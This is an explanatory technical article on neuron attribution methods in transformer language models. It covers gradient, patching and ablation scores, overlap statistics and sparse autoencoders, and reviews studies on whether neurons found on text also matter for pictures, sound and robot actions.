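# Neuron attribution across text, behaviour and the senses in multimodal models

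## What neurons, attribution and transfer mean

Neuron attribution is a family of methods for tracing a neural network's output back to individual units inside it. If a language model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", a researcher can give each unit an attribution score, which estimates how much the unit contributed to the answer. Usually the researcher then switches off the highest-scoring units and checks whether "Dublin" becomes less likely. Most results of this kind come from models that take in and produce text. But many newer systems extend a text-trained model to handle pictures, sound or robot control, so units trained on text now also process other kinds of data, or modalities. Whether the findings about those units transfer depends partly on the evidence and partly on the definition of "transfer", which can mean at least three different things.

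### The residual stream and the feed-forward block

Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words, in the case of text) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Qwen2.5-7B, a text model at the core of several multimodal systems, has 28 layers and uses vectors of 3,584 numbers, according to the model dimensions listed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward block then works on each vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so after layer $\ell$ the vector is

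$$r^{(\ell)} = r^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + u^{(\ell)}$$

where $a^{(\ell)}$ is the update from attention and $u^{(\ell)}$ the update from the feed-forward block. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the total by a fixed vector $e_w$ for every word $w$ in its output vocabulary. The result for each word is its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

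The neurons are in the feed-forward block. In Qwen2.5-7B, this block expands the 3,584 numbers to 18,944, applies a non-linear function, and compresses the result back to 3,584. Each of the 18,944 intermediate numbers is the activation of one neuron. The model has 28 layers, and so 530,432 neurons in total.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a reading of this arithmetic on which much later work relies. They treat each neuron as a small memory with a key and a value. The key $k_i$ is the neuron's row of incoming weights and the value vector $v_i$ its set of outgoing weights. For an input vector $x$ (leaving out constant terms) the block's output is

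$$u = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The better $x$ matches the key, the larger the activation $m_i$, and the more of the value vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Only $m_i$ depends on the input. After training, the value vector is the same whether the token came from text or an image. If a neuron's role differs between modalities, the difference must come from what activates it or from what later layers do with its output.

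Many newer models use gated blocks, which multiply two matches to get the activation instead of using a single match, and studies differ on which number they call the neuron. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the product. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the two factors, the gate, and also counts units inside the attention blocks as neurons.

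To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer matched text ending in the word "substitutes", while one in the last layer matched passages about television shows that shared no particular word. In general, lower layers mostly matched surface wording and upper layers mostly matched topics.

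A value vector has the same dimension as the residual stream, so one can treat it like the model's final state and compute $e_w \cdot v_i$ for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words serve as a label for the neuron. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) report that "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" are among the highest-scoring words for one value vector in the small language model GPT-2.

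Most lists are less tidy than that. In the 2022 experiment, annotators could connect 37% of the top words in GPT-2 with some concept, and 55.1% in the Wikipedia model, compared with 16% and 22.7% for random vectors with matching statistics. So the real vectors carry more meaning than noise, but people also find patterns in noise, which is a reason to test any word label by intervention. Reading value vectors as words also works least well in the lower layers. In layers 1 to 10 in the 2020 experiment, a value vector's top word almost never matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger text. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. This is probably because the lower layers do not yet encode information in the format used by the output vocabulary.

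A single label also explains little of what a block does. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer of that model. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top word was not the top word of any neuron in it.

### Six ways to score a neuron

The cheapest attribution score is the activation itself, $m_i$, or its average over the tokens of an input. One run of the model gives it for every neuron at once. A large activation shows that the input matched the key, though, and not that the output depended on it, and some neurons are highly active on nearly every input. Lin and colleagues correct for this by subtraction. For a label $c$, say "angry", out of a set of labels $C$, a neuron's score is its mean activation $\mu(c)$ on angry examples minus its mean on the other labels:

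$$s(c) = \mu(c) - \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c' \neq c}\mu(c')$$

Yamamoto and colleagues criticise scores that count how often a neuron's activation is positive. They argue that negative activations also carry information, and that a property such as cultural content does not show up in every token of a text about a culture.

The value vector gives a more direct link to the output. Neuron $i$ contributes

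$$e_w \cdot (m_i v_i) = m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$$

to the logit of word $w$. Geva and colleagues split this into a static score, $e_w \cdot v_i$, that never changes, and a coefficient, $m_i$, that varies with the input. A contribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the word's weight relative to the others, because softmax takes exponentials. The cost is one run plus some multiplication. But the score covers only the direct path from the neuron to the vocabulary. A neuron in layer 5 that matters because it activates another neuron in layer 20 gets little or no credit. The formula also presupposes that there is a word $w$ to contribute to, which is not true of every model that outputs, for example, joint angles.

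Gradients bring in the indirect paths. Let $P$ be the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the right answer. The gradient $\partial P/\partial m_i$ is the rate at which $P$ changes as the activation changes, with all later layers included, and the score is

$$s_i = m_i \, \frac{\partial P}{\partial m_i}$$

Yamamoto and colleagues derive this score as an estimate of how much $P$ would fall if the neuron were set to zero. If the slope of $P$ at $m_i$ stayed the same all the way down to 0, $P$ would fall by $s_i$. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to score all neurons. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that $P$ follows this straight line. Suppose that $P$ rises in step with the activation from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, and that the neuron's activation is 3. The slope at 3 is zero, so the score is zero, even though setting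 the neuron to zero would reduce $P$ from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients repair this case by averaging the slope along the whole way from a baseline to the actual value. With a baseline of zero,

$$s_i = m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha m_i)}{\partial m_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is one third, and multiplying by 3 gives the full loss of 1. If only one neuron moves, the integral equals its ablation effect exactly. But moving neurons one by one takes more runs than zeroing them, so the method saves computation only when many neurons move together, and then the scores no longer match the ablation effects exactly. Researchers usually approximate the integral with ten or twenty steps. Even so, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that the method takes about 25 GPU-days per task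 for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

The choice of baseline matters when comparing modalities. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients for a network's inputs, suggests a black image as the baseline for image networks and a vector of zeros for text. The scores then sum to the difference between the network's outputs on the real input and on the baseline. A black image and a zero vector may not be equally neutral, and if they aren't, the scores for images and text aren't directly comparable.

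In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the best-known use of integrated gradients on neurons. They studied BERT, an early text model that fills in blanks, using 27,738 facts such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then compared several rewordings of each fact and kept only the neurons common to most of them, to discard neurons tied to the phrasing. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864 neurons in the model. Setting them to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%.

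Zeroing the neurons that Dai and colleagues picked by activation alone made almost no difference (a cut of 1.47%). This method also picked largely the same neurons for every fact. Two facts about different relations shared, on average, 1.92 of roughly four neurons, compared with 0.09 when integrated gradients picked the neurons.

Attribution patching scores a neuron by comparing two inputs. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use pairs that differ in one detail, such as the sums 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. One could take a neuron's activation on the altered sum, insert it while the model runs on the original one, and measure the change in the output. That is activation patching, and it needs a separate run for every neuron. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that again follows the slope:

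$$s_i = (m_i' - m_i)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial m_i}$$

Here $m_i'$ is the activation on the altered input. Two forward runs and one backward run give a score for every neuron. A neuron that is equally active on both inputs scores zero, which excludes generic activity but also any neuron that helps compute both sums in the same way.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways in which the shortcut can miss neurons and other components that matter. One is the flat-slope problem described above, which is common in attention. The other is cancellation. If a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the total look negligible when it is not. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the network downstream of the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own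 activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so fixes based only on the component itself cannot work well. Zhang and Wang's correction adds a second-order term, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. They propose applying it only to the components whose scores look unreliable.

Swapping activations is also harder in practice for images and audio. The two sums line up token by token, but two photographs, or two recordings of different lengths, generally don't, so it is unclear which activation to swap for which.

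Direct ablation measures a neuron's effect without using slopes. It replaces the neuron's value with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then runs the model again and records the change. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that zero is the simplest choice but may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Ablating every neuron at every token position requires a separate run for each, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such positions for a 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters.

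Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, reduce the bill by averaging many examples of a concept, such as hate speech, into one vector and ablating each neuron once on that vector. Their score is the total change in log-probability over a set $T$ of words typical of the concept:

$$E_i = \sum_{w \in T} \left| \log p_{\text{ablated}}(w) - \log p_{\text{original}}(w) \right|$$

They read these probabilities off right after the neuron's own layer, however, so the score leaves out everything that later layers would do.

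Ablation can also miss important neurons. If either of two neurons can do the same job, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Ablating them together would reveal this, but there are far too many possible groups to test. The common compromise is to shortlist neurons using a score that takes little compute, then ablate the shortlist. Han and colleagues do this with the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

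### How pictures, sound and actions reach a text-trained model

A transformer looks up a stored vector for each text token. Pictures and recordings have no stored vectors to look up, so developers add a second network, an encoder, that turns them into a series of vectors (for a picture, typically one per small patch). A projector, usually a small network, then converts these into vectors of the length that the language model uses. The converted vectors join the sequence next to those for the words of the question and pass through the same layers and neurons. The text-trained language model is called the backbone.

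Systems differ in what happens to the backbone afterwards. Of the three audio models that Lin and colleagues study, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 both use Qwen2.5-7B as their backbone, and their developers trained it further on paired audio and text. DeSTA2.5-Audio's developers froze its backbone and trained only the adapter in front of it. Every neuron in that backbone has the same weights as in the original text model, so if one helps to recognise a voice, training on text produced it. In the other two models, the further training may have produced such a neuron. Whenever DeSTA2.5-Audio detects speech, its backbone also receives a written transcript, so some of what looks like sound processing in that model may be processing of the transcript.

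Actions are usually outputs of the backbone rather than inputs. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, and outputs commands for a robot. In one common design, the developers divide the range of each movement, such as the sideways shift of a gripper, into small steps and assign each step a token in the output vocabulary. The model then produces a movement as it would a word, and ordinary software converts the token into a motor command. In another design, a separate module takes the backbone's internal state and computes the movement as continuous numbers. The contribution formula still works for action tokens, since each has a vector $e_w$. Continuous outputs have no such vector, so only the scores based on activations, gradients or ablation can be used.

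There are therefore three kinds of data. Textual data are words that the model takes in or produces. Sensory data are recordings of the world by a sensor, such as images, video, sound or brain signals. Behavioural data record or command what an agent does, such as robot actions, joint positions or a user's clicks. In robot models behaviour is mostly output, though some also take in the current joint positions, while in a system that recommends products a user's past clicks are the input. A comparison of written and spoken versions of a question can keep the answer, and so the quantity $P$, the same. But comparing neurons for words with neurons for movements changes $P$, so the two sets of scores may differ even if the neurons do nothing unusual.

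### Three claims behind the word "transfer"

The weakest claim is that the method still works in a new modality. To test this, a researcher scores neurons on pictures or sounds exactly as on text, ablates the top ones, and checks whether performance on the task drops more than it does after ablating equally many random neurons. A larger drop would show that individual neurons matter in the new modality and that the score can identify them, but not that they are the same neurons that mattered on text.

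A stronger claim is that the same neurons are selected: scoring the written word "dog" and scoring the sound of barking give overlapping lists. The strongest is that the neurons have the same causal effect, so that ablating or steering neurons chosen on text changes the model's answers about sounds in the way that the text results predict. (Steering means changing chosen activations while the model runs.)

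None of these three claims follows from another. A method can work equally well on text and pictures but find entirely different neurons for each. It can also find the same neurons for both when they matter only for text, because another part of the network does the same job for pictures and makes them redundant. Conversely, a neuron can affect the output when its activation is forced up, even on inputs that would never have activated it, because its value vector is fixed and steering adds the same vector to the residual stream on any input. Steering an answer about a sound towards "happy" therefore doesn't show whether the model normally uses that neuron for sounds. Testing that requires ablation, which removes the neuron to see whether performance depended on it. Lin and colleagues measure overlap and run both interventions, so their study bears on all three claims, whereas many studies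 test only one.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of whether two selections agree is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets, and values in between are smaller than most readers expect. If two sets of 100 neurons have 21 in common, they contain 179 different neurons in total, so $J = 21/179$, or about 0.12, even though about a fifth of each set is also in the other. Sets that have half their members in common score only 0.33.

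Whether 0.12 is a lot depends on what chance would give. If one draws two sets of 100 at random from the 530,432 neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, the expected number in common is

$$\frac{100 \times 100}{530{,}432} \approx 0.02$$

That is 0.02 of a neuron, so in about 98 draws out of 100 the sets would have no neuron in common. (The matching Jaccard value is about 0.0001.) An overlap of 21 neurons would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A hypergeometric test, which Lin and colleagues use on their sets of 100 or 200 neurons, gives the exact probability of an overlap at least that large under random drawing.

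But more overlap than random drawing would produce is weak evidence of a shared concept. Suppose that a scoring method favours some 500 neurons that are highly active on every input, and fills both lists from that pool. The expected number in common is then $100 \times 100 / 500 = 20$, and $J$ is about 0.11, even if the modalities share no concept. This is a real risk, since half of the neurons picked by activation in the BERT experiment were the same for unrelated facts. It is better to compare matched pairs with mismatched ones. If the neurons for the written word "dog" overlap much more with those for barking than with those for mewing, the overlap is related to dogs. Lin and colleagues also make this comparison, and it deserves more weight than a tiny probability from the hypergeometric test.

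### Neurons with several meanings

Even a well-tested overlap shows only that the same neuron is on both lists, and it may be there for different reasons. The students who labelled neurons for Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of these were closely related, such as text on military subjects and text ending in "base" or "bases", but neurons can also respond to seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and uses each neuron in many combinations. A neuron could therefore be on the list for a written word because it helps represent one concept, and on the list for a picture because it helps represent another.

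The usual answer is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations in more convenient units. It takes a vector $x$ of activations from some point in the model and computes a longer vector

$$f = g\big(W(x - b) + c\big)$$

where $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned weights and $g$ is a non-linear function, traditionally one that sets negative numbers to zero. A further matrix has to rebuild $x$ from $f$. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and also pushes most entries of $f$ to be zero on any given input, so that each entry, called a feature, comes to stand for something narrower than a neuron does. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used on an 8-billion-parameter model have eight times as many features as the vectors they re-express have numbers. One can then compute the same attribution scores for features as for neurons.

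Using an autoencoder has drawbacks. Researchers have to train it first, its reconstruction is never perfect, and the leftover error can contain part of what they hoped to explain. One concept may also split across several features. Partly for these reasons, Arora and colleagues argue for going back to neurons, which they found to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In multimodal models, the choice of training data also matters, because features learned from text activations alone may not be able to describe what a picture or a voice produces at the same point in the network.

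## What attribution finds on text alone

Neuroscientists have found that people use partly separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about other people, and reasoning about physical objects. Han and colleagues tested whether language models divide their work in a similar way. They ran 46 tasks from these four domains on six text models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, selected the most important neurons for each task, and compared the selections. This is the broadest text result of its kind, which makes it a natural standard for other modalities.

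### One minimal pair

Each task consists of minimal pairs, usually about a thousand. The two prompts in a pair differ in a detail that changes the right answer. In one physical reasoning task, the model must judge whether a surface absorbs or reflects light. The prompt opens with two solved examples (wet peat moss absorbs, a window pane reflects) and then describes a third scene. In the original version, a flashlight points at rough charcoal, so the next word should be "absorbs". In the alternative, it points at the steel blade of a kitchen knife, so the next word should be "reflects".

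Let $P$ be the logit of "absorbs" minus the logit of "reflects". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the charcoal prompt and 0.5 on the blade prompt, and $P$ rises by 0.2 per unit of activation. Attribution patching multiplies the difference in activation by this slope, so the neuron's score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A positive score means the neuron supports the right answer. A neuron that responds to flashlights in general scores near zero, and so does one that distinguishes charcoal from steel but doesn't affect the answer.

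Han and colleagues take these values at the last token of the prompt and add up the scores over all pairs in the task. They use only pairs where the model gets both versions right, and only tasks where it does so for at least 60% of pairs (guessing would give 25%). For each task they keep the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

### Overlap and ablation

The average Jaccard overlap between two tasks was 12.9% if they came from the same domain and 3.0% if they came from different ones. This means a task shares about 23% of its selected neurons with another task in its domain and about 6% with a task outside it. Random drawing would give about 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains overlap far more than chance predicts. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps came close to recovering the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale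 where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

For the causal test, the researchers changed the values of one task's top neurons while the model did another task. Suppose the neurons come from a task about floating and sinking, and the model is reading the charcoal prompt. The researchers set those neurons to the values they would have on the blade prompt and leave everything else unchanged. If the judgement about light depends on the same neurons, the answer should shift towards "reflects".

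Over all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The averages for each domain were:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop on own domain | Accuracy drop on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
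| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning heavily influences the headline figure because it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain had equal weight, the same-domain drop would be about 19 points. The drop for physical reasoning, the domain most relevant to a comparison with pictures, is smaller than that. The social result is the weakest. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered social accuracy by 3.7 points, about half as much as ablating social neurons did, and neither social comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

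The size of the drops also depends on the type of ablation. Inserting values from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas setting neurons to zero only removes what they contribute. When Han and colleagues set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, the same-domain drop shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 3.7 for physical reasoning. The same-domain drop still exceeded the cross-domain drop in every domain. So a loss of a few points from zeroing neurons in a multimodal model is not necessarily a weaker result than the one on text.

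The cutoff for selecting neurons also matters. Same-domain overlap was 5.4 times cross-domain overlap for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. The specialisation is therefore mostly in the highest-scoring neurons, and studies that select a larger share of neurons should find less of it.

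In one free-form example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical errors, whereas zeroing its physical reasoning neurons led it to draw wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences. This is a single question, and the researchers zeroed 5% of the neurons to make the effect visible.

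### Whether the neurons track wording

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary. Physical tasks mention materials and objects, and social tasks mention people and feelings. The selected neurons might therefore respond to a prompt's topic and have little to do with reasoning. Han and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

First, they repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and cannot do most of the tasks. It got both versions of a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% of the time on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social tasks. The last three scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer for both versions. Same-domain overlap was still 2.67 times cross-domain overlap, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57, which was borderline significant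 (p = 0.05). If shared vocabulary alone produced the four groups, they should also have appeared in GPT-2, since it represents the meanings of words like "charcoal" and "ashamed".

This is reasonable evidence, but GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, age and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to solve the tasks. And when a model's preference barely changes between the two versions of a prompt, attribution scores for that pair may not mean much.

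In the second, more direct check, the researchers measured how similar the prompts of any two tasks were, using four methods that range from counting shared words to comparing sentence meanings with a separate neural network. Clustering the tasks by prompt similarity recovered the four domains much less well than clustering them by neuron overlap, with agreement between 0.04 and 0.39 compared with 0.78. In a regression, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for each kind of similarity. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the methods but only 0.14 with the sentence-meaning network, so the meaning of the prompts probably explains part of the pattern.

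Prompt format could also explain some of it. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples and a one-word label as the answer.

### How other text studies compare

An earlier paper, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2025), compared ten tasks in five models. It found little overlap between the components used for grammar and those used for reasoning or recalling facts, but also little overlap between the components used for different grammar tasks. Components found on one grammar task could still partly perform another, which suggests that some mechanisms are shared even where the selected components differ.

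Two studies of social reasoning found conflicting evidence. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) studied 20 language models and ablated units linked to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Performance fell on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks about implied meaning, but not on basic language tests. This pattern held for nearly all of the eight sets of test material used to locate the units.

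In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for the units behind theory of mind and mathematics in 11 language models, but could not separate the two abilities. Ablating units selected with arithmetic problems damaged theory-of-mind performance more than ablating units selected with theory-of-mind stories. On written mathematics, ablating the least active units did more damage than ablating the most active ones.

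This failure probably has more to do with how the units were selected than with the models. Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by activation, without a gradient, and used only ten stories of each kind. Their units were also numbers in the output of a whole transformer layer, not neurons in the sense used here. Work on much narrower tasks has shown that the choice of unit makes a large difference.

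### Small circuits and a neuron for state capitals

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that can carry a single behaviour, known as a circuit. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B: after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $P$ be the difference between the two logits. To evaluate a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measure how much of $P$ survives:

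$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{P_C - P_\varnothing}{P_{\text{model}} - P_\varnothing}$$

Here $P_\varnothing$ is the value with all neurons ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also run the reverse test, ablating only the circuit, which should lower the same ratio to 0.

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, with a neuron counted once for each word where it matters. Circuits built from the feed-forward block's output values, instead of the neurons inside the block, had to be about 100 times as large. Earlier studies often used those output values, which helps explain why many researchers thought neurons were a poor basis for interpretation.

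Part of the improvement came from a better attribution score, called RelP. It treats the model's non-linear parts, such as the attention weights, as constants fixed at their values for the current input, and then computes an ordinary gradient. In a gated block this leaves a product of two matches, $h(x) = s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$, where $s$ is the frozen part. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives

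$$x \cdot \nabla h(x) = 2h(x)$$

so each such block would double the credit passing through it. RelP halves the gradient at these points, and the scores again add up to the output. It needs one backward pass, where the integrated gradients in the same experiments needed ten.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the same model answered a two-step question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 high-scoring neurons. The researchers picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

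One neuron in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of this form. This switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So at least some individual neurons have a recognisable and fairly consistent effect across related prompts. This doesn't mean that the neuron alone stores the capitals. Nor does it mean that most neurons are this easy to interpret, since the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand.

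The descriptions came from an automated system that summarises the text on which each neuron is most active, and they can mislead. In the agreement task, the system labelled the positive activations of the highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun "podem", a Portuguese verb form, and gave the negative ones a vague phrase about objects or concepts. Inspection showed that the negative activations occur on plural subjects in English, which is the information the task requires.

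### Physical scenes in words and in pictures

All 46 tasks in the modularity study are presented as text. In the flashlight example, the prompt names the charcoal and the steel blade, so the model doesn't have to recognise either material from its appearance. The physical-domain neurons are therefore for reasoning about descriptions of physical scenes. They may also be involved when a model sees such scenes, but the experiment doesn't test this.

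The missing test is to show a vision-language model photographs of a flashlight pointed at charcoal and at a knife, ask the same question, and ablate the neurons selected on the written version. As of December 2026, no published test of this kind is known for the neurons Han and colleagues identified, though their paper dates only from August.

Two related studies used multimodal models but did not fill the gap. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) located units for language, mathematics and theory of mind in a model that also takes in images and sound, but they presented the test material as text, bypassing the image and audio encoders. Jamaa and colleagues used written arithmetic to select units in five vision-language models, then ablated them and tested the models on image-based benchmarks.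 Ablating these units did no more damage than ablating control units. The same selection method also failed on written mathematics, so this result is not evidence that neurons change roles between text and pictures.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison, scoring neurons and attention heads separately on text and image versions of the same tasks. In one task, three vision-language models had to name the colour of an object in a scene, with the scene given as either a picture or a written description. Across five tasks, the components selected for the two versions had almost no overlap at the scene tokens. Overlap was 12% at the question tokens and 38% at the last token, on a scale where 0% is the overlap of random sets and 100% means the sets are identical.

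The last token is also where Han and colleagues scored their neurons, so they selected them from the part of the computation where text and pictures are most likely to share neurons. Even there, the overlap was far from complete. But performance hardly dropped when Nikankin and colleagues swapped the last-token components of the text and image circuits, so different components apparently did similar work. A low overlap between words and pictures would therefore not by itself show that neurons found on text are useless for pictures.

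## The same object as a word and as a picture

Nikankin and colleagues compared whole tasks. A narrower way to look for shared neurons is to follow one object, such as a horse, through the text and photographs a model processes and the captions and sometimes pictures it generates. Research of this kind began in 2021 with the discovery of neurons that seemed to represent an object in any form. Later studies kept that idea but revised much of the detail, including which part of a model converts a picture into a word, and whether the neurons used to write a word also help to draw the object.

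### Pictures of words in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, a system trained to match images with their captions. OpenAI, which built CLIP, describes one neuron in its image network that responds to a spider, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the word "spider". The researchers compared such neurons to cells in the human brain that respond both to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

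The word "spider" reached the neuron as an image of printed letters, though, because CLIP's image network takes in only pixels. The neuron therefore connects two kinds of picture, not a picture and a text token. Training on images and captions together also encouraged CLIP to learn to recognise printed words. The connection is strong enough to cause mistakes. A finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and forcing it to activate can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

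Not every concept had its own neuron. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was spread across many neurons.

### A horse neuron in a text-only model

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, asked whether neurons trained only on text would respond to pictures. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and BEIT, an image encoder trained on images without any text. Only a linear projection connected them. It converts each of BEIT's vectors from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the size GPT-J uses. Earlier researchers had trained this projection on captioned images while keeping both networks frozen. GPT-J receives 196 projected vectors, one for each image patch, followed by the words "A picture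 of", and completes the caption.

Because GPT-J's weights never changed, any neuron that helps it describe a picture got its weights from text. To find such neurons, Schwettmann and colleagues took the first noun $c$ in each caption and computed

$$g_i = z_i\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_i}$$

for every neuron at every patch. Here $y_c$ is the noun's logit and $z_i$ is the neuron's value before the non-linear function. This is the gradient score from text research, taken one step earlier in the block. They then read each high-scoring neuron's value vector as a list of words. They counted a neuron as interpretable if at least seven of its top ten entries were English words of three or more letters, and about half of the high-scoring neurons passed.

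The clearest example is neuron 2019 in layer 14, whose top words include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". It is most active at image patches that show a horse. The researchers also compared the image regions where neurons were most active with outlines that people had drawn around objects in 12 categories. The regions for high-scoring neurons matched the outlines better than those for random neurons from the same layers.

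Most of the results are less clear than the one for the horse neuron. For one test picture, the seven highest-scoring neurons had labels to do with animals, birds, aircraft, boats, insects, whales and islands. On CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a text fits an image, the neurons' word lists averaged 23.43, close to the 23.62 for GPT-J's own captions. But lists paired with the wrong images averaged 21.74, less than two points lower.

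The ablation test gives stronger evidence. For each picture, the researchers removed between 50 and 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons and let GPT-J write a new caption. With 6,400 neurons removed, or about 1.4% of the total, the probability of the original noun fell by 80% on average. Removing as many random neurons from the same layers left it almost unchanged. Three of the published examples show how the captions changed:

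| Neurons ablated | First picture | Second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a man surfing on a wave | a dog with a cat | a man and his horse |
| 50 | a man in a kayak on a lake | a dog and a cat | a man and his horse |
| 100 | a man in a kayak on a lake | a lion and a zebra | the soldiers on the road |
| 800 | a man in a kayak | a tiger and a tiger | the soldiers |
| 6,400 | a girl in the water | a tiger | the soldiers |

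When the researchers removed 6,400 random neurons, the captions for all three pictures stayed the same. Removing the selected neurons changed the captions, but they were still grammatical, and two stayed close to the subject. The surfer became someone in a kayak, and the pets became wild animals. This suggests that the selected neurons supplied the specific noun while others still conveyed "water" or "animal".

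So when this model is given pictures, attribution finds neurons that matter for its output. But Schwettmann and colleagues did not score the same neurons on written sentences about horses. They connected neuron 2019 to the word "horse" only through its value vector, and the study does not show that GPT-J relies on this neuron when it reads about horses and then writes the word.

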